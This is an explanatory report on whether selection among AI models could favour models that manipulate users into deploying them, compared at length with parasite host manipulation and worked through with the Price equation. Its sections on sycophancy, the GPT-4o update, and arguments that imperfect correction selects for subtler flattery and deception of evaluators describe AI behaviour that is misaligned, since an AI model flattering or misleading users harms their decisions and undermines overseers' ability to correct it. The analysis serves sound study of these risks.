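# Can selection produce AI systems that get people to deploy more of them?

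## Background: how a parasite changes its host's behaviour, and how an AI model spreads

Artificial intelligence (AI) models differ in how they affect the people who use them, and those people help to decide which models stay in use. If some models influence their users in ways that lead to more use, such models could become more common than their rivals for that reason alone. The question is whether this can happen, how much evidence there is that it does, and what people can do about it. (A model that deliberately copied itself onto other computers would pose a different problem.)

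This process can occur without intention if models vary, later models resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some of the differences affect how widely each model spreads. Suppose a company tries out two versions of a chatbot, keeps the one that people come back to more often, and builds the next version from it. If people came back because that version flattered them, the company has made flattery more common without asking for it and without the chatbot planning it.

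Biologists know this pattern well from parasites, and the biology shows what anyone making this kind of claim has to establish.

### Host manipulation and the extended phenotype

A parasite lives in or on another organism, its host, and takes what it needs at the host's expense. Some parasites also change how the host behaves. Hafer-Hahmann (2019), in *Behavior out of control*, defines host manipulation as a change in the host that increases the parasite's fitness beyond what the parasite would gain from normal exploitation. By this definition, a worm that makes its host thin by eating the host's food is only exploiting it, not manipulating it. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Extended Phenotype* in the London Review of Books, defines fitness roughly as the number of offspring one can expect from individuals of a given genetic make-up in a given environment. The term does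 not refer to quality or health.

The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* needs three hosts in turn, as *No evidence for quorum sensing during egg hatching* (Kerns, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes. Its eggs hatch in water into swimming larvae. A copepod, a crustacean a millimetre or two long, swallows a larva, which develops in the copepod's body cavity. A three-spined stickleback, a small fish, then eats the copepod, and the worm does most of its growing inside the fish. After a bird eats the fish, the worm matures in the bird's gut within a few days and reproduces there, and its eggs leave in the bird's droppings.

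Being eaten is therefore good or bad for the larva depending on its age. The larva dies if a fish eats the copepod too early, but it also dies, along with the copepod, if no fish ever eats it. While the larva is too young to infect a fish, the copepod moves less than an uninfected one would, and predators are less likely to catch it. Once the larva is ready, the copepod becomes more active again, and a stickleback is more likely to eat it.

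To measure this, researchers put copepods in the small wells of a plate, drop the plate three millimetres to imitate a failed attack by a predator, and film how much the animals move afterwards. Hafer-Hahmann recorded them six to eight days after infection, before the larva can infect a fish, and again at 13 to 15 days, when it can. The later rise in activity is less clear-cut than popular accounts suggest. In a similar test in Hafer and Milinski (2015), *When parasites disagree*, infected copepods became much more active as their larvae matured, but only about as active as uninfected copepods. Earlier work they cite did find an effect beyond that level, mostly in how long the copepods took to recover from the simulated attack.

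Tapeworm larvae differ slightly in their effects on copepods, and some of those differences are inherited. Larvae whose copepods keep still at first and move about later reach a fish more often, so more of the next generation's eggs carry the genes behind that timing. Over many generations, the result looks like a strategy, though no tapeworm plans it. Cloutier (2013) writes in *Host manipulation by parasites*, a review of a book on the subject, that parasite evolution has no goal or direction.

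The lancet liver fluke is a flatworm that lives in ants before maturing in grazing mammals. In cool weather, an infected ant climbs a plant and locks its jaws onto it, where a grazing animal may swallow the ant. Gasque and Fredensborg (2023), in *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, observed 1,264 infected ants in a Danish forest and saw them let go as the day warmed, which probably protects both ant and fluke from the heat.

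Richard Dawkins's 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype* gave biologists a general way to describe these cases. An organism's phenotype is its observable characteristics, such as eye colour or behaviour. Dawkins argued that a gene's effects extend beyond the body that carries it. A spider's web is as much a product of spider genes as the spider's legs are, and by the same reasoning a copepod's sluggishness can be a product of tapeworm genes. Hughes (2013), in *Pathways to understanding the extended phenotype*, distinguishes three kinds of extended phenotype: structures that animals build, such as beaver dams; the effects of parasites on their hosts; and action at a distance, as when a cuckoo chick gets a bird of another species to feed it. In this report, the term means an effect that genes in one organism have on another.

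Of these, the cuckoo chick is the most like a chatbot. It gives off signals that its host responds to out of habit, without living inside the host or altering its body chemistry.

Dawkins excluded an architect's building from the architect's extended phenotype, because a good building does not make the architect's genes more common. The same limit applies to AI. A model may have a large effect on people that does not change which models they copy. Such an effect may do harm, but it is not the AI counterpart of host manipulation.

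Odd behaviour in an infected animal may benefit the parasite, but it may also be an accident of infection, a defence by the host, or an effect the parasite inherited from an ancestor that lived under other conditions. Researchers at first tended to assume that the parasite benefited, according to Thomas, Moore and colleagues (2007) in *Parasites that Manipulate Their Hosts*, and later researchers considered the other explanations. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats, makes rats less afraid of the smell of cats, which helps it get from rat to cat. It also seems to cause slight personality changes in humans, but these do not benefit the parasite, because cats do not normally eat humans. The changes may come from the parasite's adaptation to rodents, or they may just be symptoms of illness.

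A behaviour that helps a parasite spread is a side effect if selection did not favour it for that reason. Some of the behaviour linked to *S. solidus* may be a side effect too. Hafer and Milinski mention that a parasite draining its host's energy can leave the host hungry, and a hungry animal takes more risks to find food. But hunger does not easily explain why the copepod first becomes less active, so the copepod is a better example than most. The case is weaker for the infected stickleback, which also behaves oddly. According to *The parasite Schistocephalus solidus secretes proteins with putative host manipulation functions*, nobody had shown that the fish's behaviour benefits the worm, and the worm's bulk or the fish's immune response might account for it.

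Even excluding the doubtful cases, parasites of more than one or two species manipulate their hosts. Hafer-Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, pooled 207 studies of parasitic worms and concluded that manipulation has probably evolved many times independently.

### How an AI model comes to exist in more copies

A language model is a computer program that produces text. It runs on a neural network, which is made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples until the network is good at predicting how a piece of text continues. The trained weights are saved as a large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, and a company can run thousands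 of identical copies at once.

The plainest difference between an AI model and a tapeworm is that the worm lays its own eggs, while a model ordinarily spreads because people copy the file, pay for the chips, sign up for the product or decide what to train next. The model's "host" is therefore the person or organisation whose decisions keep it running or spread it. Propagation means growth in the number of a model's running copies, its users, or the successors that inherit its traits, and a model's fitness is how much it propagates compared with its rivals.

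Developers make the first decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they collect and filter data and then carry out pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns general patterns from text, images or sound. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so funders also have a say in which models are built.

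Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text, and post-training turns it into a helpful assistant. OpenAI says it starts post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which it trains the base model further on a broad set of ideal responses (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

Training on human feedback usually follows. In its standard form, people see two or more responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would choose. The language model then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The people who give feedback thus shape the model's behaviour without writing rules. They can judge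 only what they see at the time, so a wrong response that pleases them can score higher than a correct one they dislike.

Some post-training does not depend on people's approval. For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward answers that a computer has verified.

The developer's managers then decide whether to release the model, based on tests. These often include an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups respond. The evidence can conflict, as it did in April 2025 for an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Users who tried the update responded well, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update, and in *Expanding on sycophancy* it called that the wrong decision.

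How a developer releases a model affects who controls the copies afterwards. With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them, and the developer cannot take those copies back.

After a model is released, many different people and organisations decide whether to use it. Individuals choose an assistant or accept the one that came with their phone. An employer picks one for its whole staff. Other companies build a model into their products, such as a customer service chatbot, and their customers may never learn which model they are talking to. One purchasing manager can do more to spread a model than many thousands of enthusiastic users. Developers also build models into agents, which are systems that carry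 out long tasks with little supervision. People who choose an agent have incomplete information about how it will behave. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that agents make testing harder to separate from use, because tests before release do not reliably predict how an agent will behave once it is running.

A model can also leave successors. Its developer may train the next version from the same weights, on much of the same data, or with the same recipe and product goals. Developers, including rivals, may also train new models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Models connected in any of these ways form a lineage. It is hard to say which of these connections corresponds to a gene.

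Finally, models go out of use. Chips can't serve a new model while they are serving an old one, so the developer of a closed model eventually shuts it down. An open-weight model goes out of use only when the last people running it lose interest.

### Sycophancy, engagement and ordinary popularity

One way manipulation might enter this process is through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Sycophancy can include validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, all of which OpenAI listed in its description of the April 2025 update. Developers can also cause it unintentionally. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, qualities a company wants in a model, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects.

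Engagement optimisation is the practice of choosing or training models by how often, how long or how loyally people use them. A company can do this openly, by making time spent in the app a target, or half-knowingly, by keeping whichever version gets more return visits in an A/B test. The practice need not produce sycophancy, which is a property of the model itself, because people also return to a model that gives them correct answers.

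Passive adoption is the deployment that a model would get without manipulation, because it is useful, cheap or already installed. It could account for most of the growth in AI use. For the comparison with parasites to hold, a model's behaviour must influence the people who decide whether to deploy it, so that it spreads more than it would through passive adoption, just as the tapeworm has to do better than it would in a copepod that behaved normally.

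To judge whether selection produces such models, we first need to know what people copy and who decides which copies survive, because traits cannot accumulate unless something carries them from one model to the next. We also need to weigh the benefits of manipulation against its drawbacks, since a model that everyone would adopt anyway has little to gain from it. The next step is a test that distinguishes behaviour that raises use at the user's expense from behaviour that raises use by helping. Only then can we judge the evidence on training by user approval, on users who grow attached to a model or to a character it plays, and on competition between developers. Selection might also favour AI that benefits people, so we also need to know when it would. What users, companies and governments can do to resist manipulation depends on all of these answers.

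## What is being copied, and who decides which copies survive

### Lewontin's conditions and four things that people copy

Models can evolve under the same three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 as jointly sufficient for natural selection: variation (individuals differ), heredity (successors resemble the individuals they came from) and differential reproduction (the differences affect how many successors each individual leaves). In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich ask how well AI meets these conditions.

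The conditions do not require genes, living things, or anyone to intend the result. A farmer who breeds only from the calmest bulls meets them, and so does a market in which some products sell well and lead to new versions. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) holds that today's AI models already meet them, because people copy models, the models vary, and people reuse some more than others.

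Knowing that AI models evolve does not tell us which traits will spread. Models could become cheaper and faster while their sycophancy stayed the same. Selection can spread sycophancy only if models differ in how sycophantic they are, a model's successors tend to share its level, and that level affects how widely the model spreads.

Whether this is so depends on what we take the "individual" to be. There are at least four candidates.

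| What people copy | One generation | How faithfully traits pass on | Who decides what survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | One copying of the file | Almost perfectly | The developer; for open weights, anyone who has the file |
| A model lineage | One new version or derivative | In part, since developers change traits on purpose | Developers, then buyers and users |
| A training recipe or product metric | One training run or release | The rule passes on exactly, its effects less so | Managers and researchers, including those at rival companies |
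| A persona | One new conversation that calls it up | Loosely, because a model re-creates the character from text | Users, and developers who retrain the model underneath |

Copying a file of weights introduces hardly any errors, so heredity is nearly perfect but copying supplies almost no variation. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because the viruses do not mutate, although some spread faster than others. Selection among fixed files can make one existing model more common than another, as when a company keeps the version that did better in an A/B test, but it cannot produce a model more sycophantic than any already on offer.

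New variants appear when developers train a model further, and the best record of this comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models there and traced which ones derived from which. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the eighteen that came directly from the original, thirteen were quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and five were fine-tuned, meaning trained further. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

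Which model counts as fittest depends on the measure. The most downloaded model on the site was a tool for detecting explicit images, while an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, had the most direct derivatives.

To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata, the short records that list details such as a model's licence, language and task. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random, as expected if traits are inherited. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. Small random mutations would produce the opposite pattern, because each child would differ from the parent in its own way, and the two children would differ from each other even more. Siblings end up more alike than parent and child when developers change them in the same direction. Over the generations, licences became more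 permissive, models shifted from supporting many languages to supporting only English, and documentation got shorter.

In these families, developers' preferences can quickly outweigh what a model inherits. The data do not show whether sycophancy is passed on in the same way, because a fine-tuned model can keep its parent's tags, such as its licence, while behaving quite differently towards people. The data also do not cover closed models.

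Developers also take ideas and data from models outside their own lineage. Biologists call this horizontal transmission, as opposed to vertical transmission from parent to offspring. It is common in bacteria, but Boudry and Friederich expect it to be especially common in AI, where it mixes lineages and makes a trait's success depend less on the success of any one of them. A trait can then spread widely even if the lineage it started in dies out.

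The training recipe is therefore a serious candidate for what is being copied. A company may train a new model from scratch and still reproduce the old model's manner because it rewards the same kinds of answer. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems facing survival pressures. Drexler's point counts against the idea that today's models have evolved a drive to survive. It also suggests looking for the source of inherited sycophancy in the training recipe. A rival can adopt a product metric such as "the share of users who come back the next day" without seeing any code. Two models with no weights in common could therefore become sycophantic because their developers used the same metric.

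A persona can also pass between lineages if a user pastes the text that calls it up into another company's model. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) include prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-ons that modify a model's behaviour) among the parts of an AI agent that can persist and be inherited. Establishing whether personas actually spread this way would require separate evidence about what users do.

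The line between one generation and the next is not always clear, since a company can double the number of copies it runs without releasing anything new. This is less of a problem than it seems because evolution may not require reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve when its environment affects which variants remain, even if none reproduce. For AI, one can choose a fixed period, such as six months, and measure how much each lineage grew.

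Sycophancy is most likely to build up in lineages and recipes, since both change from one generation to the next but keep much of what came before.

### The Price equation

Even if all three conditions hold for sycophancy, it may still become less common, because developers can train it out of their models faster than selection spreads it. The Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in the 1970s, separates these two effects. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of it that can be written as

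Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a lineage's score on some trait, and z̄ is the average score across the population, weighted by each lineage's share. Δz̄ is the change in that average over one generation. The growth factor w is how many times larger a lineage is at the end of the generation than at the start, and w̄ is the average growth factor.

The first term is the effect of selection. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between growth and the trait. It is positive if lineages with higher scores tend to grow faster, negative if they tend to grow more slowly, and zero if there is no such tendency.

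The second term is the effect of changes within lineages, which biologists call transmission. Δz is how much a lineage's score changes from one generation to the next, and E means the average across the population. Multiplying by w gives more weight to the lineages that grew more.

Suppose two lineages of chatbot each have half the market. On a sycophancy scale from 0 to 1, the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.6, so the average is 0.40. The first stays the same size (growth factor w = 1.0) and the second grows by a fifth (w = 1.2), so the average growth factor is 1.1.

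The more sycophantic lineage now has 0.6/1.1, or about 54.5 per cent, of the market, and the other has about 45.5 per cent. If neither chatbot has changed, the new average is 0.545 × 0.6 + 0.455 × 0.2, or about 0.418. The equation gives the same answer, since dividing the covariance of 0.02 by 1.1 gives a rise of about 0.018.

Deliberate correction can outweigh selection. Suppose both developers retrain their models and cut each score by 0.03. The second term is then −0.03, which more than cancels the 0.018 from selection, so the average falls to about 0.388 even though the more sycophantic lineage still gains market share.

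The size of the correction needed depends on who makes it. If both developers retrain, each would have to cut its chatbot's score by about 0.018 to hold the average at 0.40. If only the developer of the more sycophantic chatbot retrains, it would have to cut that chatbot's score by about 0.033. That developer may also have less commercial reason to act, since its product is the one growing.

The second term can also be positive. If the developers train on users' approval and this raises each score by 0.03, the average rises to about 0.448. Most of that increase comes from training rather than from the market, so someone who looked only at market shares would miss most of it.

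If the same growth factors applied for ten generations without retraining, the average sycophancy score would reach about 0.54. Selection could not raise it above 0.6, the score of the more sycophantic lineage, unless training or further development produced a more sycophantic variant.

The equation does not show why the two lineages grow at different rates. The more sycophantic chatbot might be growing because it is cheaper or because a phone company installed it on every handset, and the arithmetic would be the same. Its sycophancy would then spread as a side effect of whatever made the product popular. A positive covariance is a reason to look for manipulation, but it is not evidence that manipulation caused the growth.

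### Is AI domesticated?

Researchers disagree about whether selection among AI models will tend to work against people. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that competition will favour selfish systems. By "selfish" he meant behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. He argued that companies and governments will adopt the most effective AI agents to beat their rivals, and that those agents will tend to be deceptive and have weak moral constraints. He also described something close to sycophancy, where people reward a model for saying what they think is true, so a model that repeats their mistakes may do better than one that corrects them.

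Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in design, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Some populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution and others are marginal. An empire, for example, is a marginal case because it can outgrow its rivals but has no clear offspring.

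On this view, AI is some way from the clear cases. Developers copy features from rival lineages and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small steps. The most important difference for Boudry and Friederich is that people choose which models to develop and release, and can foresee some of the results.

Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI with domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. This process meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet it has produced nearly the opposite of selfishness. They add that domesticated animals are not necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

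They argue that commercial competition need not change this if customers and regulators want safe products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures came to light after a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels published an analysis in PNAS. They distinguish two kinds of scenario in the abstract, which The Living Library reprints. Under breeder selection, people set the criteria and control reproduction. Under ecosystem selection, whatever spreads in an open environment persists, and people's control weakens. They warn that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even in very simple systems. For example, parasitic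 programs evolved in Tierra, an experiment in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

Müller and his co-authors also worry about breeder selection. Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits that do not make animals harder to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might make AI harder to control. A figure in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* shows this contrast. Müller and his co-authors also point out that AI has many breeders with different aims. A developer may select for docility, and a platform that uses the model may then select for engagement.

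Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval farmers had no central breeding programme, but thousands of their separate decisions gave us our crops and dogs. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction. He also doubts that intelligence makes a system harder to control, since chess programs far surpass the best human players and are no harder to switch off. He compares a company that selects AI for engagement to a tobacco company that makes its cigarettes as addictive as it can. He argues that the harm is real but comes from people pursuing profit, not from blind evolution.

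The point about variety is weaker for sycophancy than for most traits. Users hold very different opinions, but many of them like to hear that they are right. A model that agrees with each user will please many users who disagree with each other, so thousands of separate choices could all favour the same trait. The point about variety would be stronger if enough users disliked flattery and switched to a blunter model.

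PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's argument in July 2026, together with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its phenotype, that is, its behavior, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responded that breeders have nearly always worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

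Much of this dispute is about how close AI is to escaping human control. Sycophancy could spread even if AI never escapes, so the more important question here is how well breeder selection works when people are fully in charge.

### When a model influences its breeder

A language model can affect the judgement that people use to select it, whereas a dog that bites a breeder doesn't persuade the breeder that biting is good. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that their business plan is excellent, and this praise influences them to rate the answer as helpful. If the developer trains the next version on thousands of such ratings, the model becomes more sycophantic at its users' expense, even though people made every decision.

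Boudry and Friederich use "domestication" to mean that people decide which models to copy, whether or not they judge well. Even among animals, domestication may involve less control than the word suggests. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that people usually assume domestic species are under human control, but that these species arose from a wider range of interactions.

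Boudry and Friederich consider a similar case, the cocker spaniel. They think spaniels have floppy ears and soft fur simply because people wanted cute dogs and bred them, so it is misleading to say that spaniel genes manipulate breeders by making the dogs irresistible. That seems right for spaniels, since breeders can see the trait they want. The person with the business plan, however, wanted an accurate opinion and got one that only seemed accurate. If that person keeps using the chatbot because of the mistake, the chatbot has gained a user by misleading them.

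Müller and his co-authors raise the harder case of cannabis, asking who was controlling whom when people bred it to be stronger. Boudry answers that if AI manipulates us only in this sense, it adds to familiar worries about addiction. They disagree partly about words. Boudry objects to calling such products selfish, but host manipulation does not require a motive.

Boudry also objects that a deployed model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is true of a finished model if nobody uses its conversations to decide what to build or run next. But if the developer trains on users' reactions, or keeps whichever version users return to more often, a model's success in pleasing people affects which models come after it.

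Boudry's best answer is that developers notice and correct the problem. He and Friederich argue that deception could build up through natural selection only if each generation were slightly more deceptive than the last and the designers never responded effectively. In practice, Boudry says, companies retrain models that appear deceptive, so deception makes a model less fit. Retraining enters the Price equation through the second term, which was larger than the first in the example above. A model that misleads its users may still not mislead engineers and outside researchers, who can test it on questions with known answers instead of relying on how its answers made anyone feel.

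This is a strong answer, but it holds only if someone's judgement stays independent of the model's influence and the company acts on that judgement. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 met the first condition but at first failed the second. Expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions and recognised the problem only afterwards.

Correction may also favour the behaviours it misses. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warn that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If developers train out the flattery that testers recognise, subtler flattery may remain and keep winning approval. In Harris's mathematical model, selection favours deception as well as capability if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness. Developers do have an advantage over doctors, because they can replace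 every copy of a closed model at once, but they cannot do this with open-weight models.

Sycophancy is also likely to be harder to correct than the dangers in Boudry and Friederich's examples. Everyone can see that a plane has crashed, and passengers can choose another airline. But someone who made a bad decision after a chatbot praised their plan may blame bad luck and go on trusting the chatbot. The developer will not learn of the mistake from that person's ratings, so it has to check the advice against what happened.

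## Working out when manipulation would pay

Manipulation would not always spread, even if developers never corrected it. Changing a host's behaviour has a downside, such as using up a parasite's energy or damaging a chatbot's reputation for accuracy. Selection favours manipulation only when the extra spread outweighs that downside. Biologists have worked out when this should happen in parasites, and their equations show what we would need to know about AI to make the same calculation.

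### Why more manipulation is not always better

A worm that uses energy to change its host's behaviour has less energy for growing and laying eggs. Because of this trade-off, Poulin (1994), in *The evolution of parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, argued that selection favours an optimal level of manipulation rather than the maximum. A tapeworm that put all its energy into making its copepod reckless might reach a fish almost every time, but it would have none left for reproduction. At the optimum, a little more effort would reduce the worm's reproduction as much as better transmission to the next host would increase it.

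Poulin predicted that this level would be higher when:

- each host contains fewer parasites
- a larger share of hosts carries the parasite
- the infected host, or the parasite inside it, lives for a shorter time
- passive transmission, which happens without any manipulation, is less likely
- the parasite is less fecund, meaning that it produces fewer offspring.

If fish eat most copepods anyway, passive transmission is likely, and a larva gains little by making its own copepod easier to catch. A long host life span plausibly reduces the gain too, because it gives passive transmission more time to happen. Crowding matters because parasites in the same host can benefit from each other's manipulation.

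### Free riders

The biologist Sam Brown modelled this problem of shared benefits in 1999. Cézilly, Perrot-Minnot and Rigaud (2014) explain in *Cooperation and conflict in host manipulation* that each parasite in Brown's model loses fitness through its own effort, but its chance of transmission depends on the total effort of all the parasites in the host. Manipulation is therefore a public good, and a parasite can be a free rider, gaining from another's manipulation without contributing to it.

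The lancet liver fluke, which makes ants bite onto plants, is an extreme case. One fluke attaches to the ant's brain and causes the biting, while the others stay in the ant's body cavity. When a grazing animal swallows the ant, the fluke in the brain dies and the rest mature. This sacrifice makes evolutionary sense if the flukes are clones, because the survivors carry the same genes as the one that died. Vickery and Poulin (2009), in *The evolution of host manipulation by parasites*, thought the flukes were very likely clones but noted that genetic data had yet to confirm it.

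Free riding should be more common among less closely related parasites. Leung, Keeney and Poulin (2010), in *Genetics, intensity-dependence, and host manipulation in the trematode Curtuteria australis*, studied a fluke that lives in New Zealand cockles and must get into a shorebird called the oystercatcher. Its larvae form cysts in the foot that a cockle uses to bury itself, and enough cysts near the tip stop the cockle from burrowing. Birds are then about seven times as likely to eat it. But a fish that cannot host the fluke also bites off the tips of stranded cockles' feet, which killed more than 17 per cent of the flukes at one site. Flukes at the base of the foot avoid the fish and still benefit when a bird eats the cockle.

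Leung and colleagues expected new larvae to settle at the safe base of a cockle's foot if many flukes were already at the tip. To test this, they exposed 53 cockles to dyed larvae and later counted the cysts in each part of the foot. Instead, the more flukes a cockle already had at the tip, the larger the share of new larvae that settled there. The correlation was weak. Close kinship is unlikely to explain it, because the flukes in a wild cockle are mostly different clones.

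The researchers favor a threshold explanation. In cockles of this size, burrowing fails only once roughly 100 to 150 cysts are at the tip, so a larva that helps to reach that number may gain more than it risks. They also considered whether earlier cysts scar the skin and make it easier to enter, but cysts at the base did not attract newcomers in this way. If the threshold explanation is right, free riding is less of an obstacle when manipulation works only if enough parasites take part.

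### How much effort should selection favour?

Vickery and Poulin calculated the effort that selection should favour when parasites share a host. They measure a parasite's effort, x, as the share of its future reproduction that it gives up, so x = 0.2 means a fifth fewer offspring. If the parasites do not compete for resources inside the host, each one's fitness is

W = (1 − x)(p₀ + bNx̄)

The first bracket is the parasite's remaining share of reproduction, and the second is its chance of reaching the next host. Here p₀ is the passive transmission rate, N is the number of parasites in the host, and x̄ is their average effort. The efficiency of manipulation, b, is how much the chance of transmission rises for each unit of effort.

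Suppose that a new variant makes slightly more effort than the others. If one parasite carries it, relatives in the same host may carry it too. Relatedness, r, runs from 0 for unrelated parasites to 1 for clones. When one parasite makes an extra unit of effort because of its genes, the total effort in the host rises on average by

R = 1 + (N − 1)r

The 1 is the parasite's own contribution, and (N − 1)r is the expected contribution of the others. So R is 1 if the parasites are unrelated and N if they are all clones.

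The extra unit of effort raises the chance of transmission by bR. This benefits only the reproduction that the parasite has left, so the gain is (1 − x)bR. The loss is one unit of reproduction, multiplied by the chance of transmission that would have made it count, p₀ + bNx̄. Selection favours more effort when the gain exceeds the loss, and less when the loss exceeds the gain. At the stable level, x*, every parasite makes the same effort and the two are equal:

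(1 − x*)bR = p₀ + bNx*

Dividing both sides by b and rearranging gives

x* = (R − p₀/b) / (R + N)

Once a population has settled at x*, rare variants that make more or less effort do worse. The ratio p₀/b compares the transmission a parasite gets without effort with the transmission it can get through effort. If this ratio is at least R, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and selection favours no manipulation.

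The table gives the stable effort for two values of this ratio.

| Parasites in the host | R | x* when p₀/b = 0.2 | x* when p₀/b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Four, unrelated | 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Four clones | 4 | 0.475 | 0.35 |

Suppose p₀ is 2 per cent and b is 0.1, so p₀/b is 0.2. A lone parasite then gives up 40 per cent of its reproduction, which raises its chance of transmission from 2 to 6 per cent and its fitness from 0.020 to 0.036 (0.6 × 0.06). A lone parasite should never give up more than half of its reproduction, and it should give up that much only if passive transmission is zero.

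If four unrelated parasites all made the clones' effort of 0.475, each would have a fitness of about 0.110, compared with 0.071 at their stable effort of 0.16. But a free rider that made no effort while the other three kept to 0.475 would have a fitness of about 0.163, so variants that make less effort would spread until the average fell to 0.16. Clones avoid this decline because a variant that makes less effort shares its host with copies of itself that also make less effort, so it loses their help.

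If passive transmission is six times as high, at 12 per cent, p₀/b is 1.2. Manipulation is then worthwhile only for the clones, because when one makes more effort, the other three do too.

The table also shows that Poulin's prediction about crowding depends on relatedness. As the number of parasites in a host increases, each one makes less effort if they are unrelated and more if they are clones. Even unrelated parasites may change the host's behaviour more when there are several of them, because four parasites each making an effort of 0.16 make a combined effort of 0.64, compared with 0.40 for one alone.

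Parasites in the same host may also compete for food or space. Vickery and Poulin add this by subtracting N/K from the first bracket, where K is the number of parasites at which competition alone would leave none of them able to reproduce. The stable effort becomes

x* = (R(1 − N/K) − p₀/b) / (R + N)

If K is 10 and p₀/b is 0.2, competition lowers the effort of four clones from 0.475 to 0.275, and that of four unrelated parasites from 0.16 to 0.08. Competition makes reaching the next host less valuable, because the parasite arrives with less capacity to reproduce. Vickery and Poulin tried four other ways of representing competition, and effort fell in those too.

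This result depends on how competition and manipulation combine to reduce reproduction. If competition removes a fixed fraction of the reproduction that remains after manipulation, it reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the stable effort does not change.

### Do real parasites fit the equations?

The timing of manipulation fits the theory well. In the 2026 meta-analysis of parasitic worms, Hafer-Hahmann compared infected and uninfected hosts across 1,635 observations, using standard deviations to make different kinds of measurement comparable. Worms that were ready for their next host changed their current host's behaviour or appearance by an average of 0.72 standard deviations in ways likely to make it easier prey, while worms that were not ready had no clear effect (0.08). The copepod's early sluggishness is therefore less typical of parasitic worms than the later rise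 in risk.

The effect was also larger when the right predator was nearby (0.63) than when there was no predator (0.29). This makes sense if odd behaviour has drawbacks, because it brings no benefit when nothing is there to eat the host.

The predictions about which species should manipulate most did much worse. If passive transmission weakens the incentive, worms should manipulate less in hosts that predators often eat anyway. Hafer-Hahmann used the host's size and its place in the food web as rough measures of how often predators eat it. Neither clearly predicted the strength of manipulation, and the host's life span didn't either. Worms that manipulated more strongly were also not clearly smaller as adults, although manipulation might be expected to stunt them by using up resources.

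These are weak tests, since an average for a whole species may not reflect the predators in a particular pond. Hafer-Hahmann cites one study that compared separate populations of gammarids, which are small crustaceans, and found a tendency towards weaker manipulation where there were more fish. Slow evolution is a less convincing explanation for the poor fit, because manipulation changes quickly under selection in the laboratory. The meta-analysis also found strong signs of publication bias, with less precise studies reporting larger effects.

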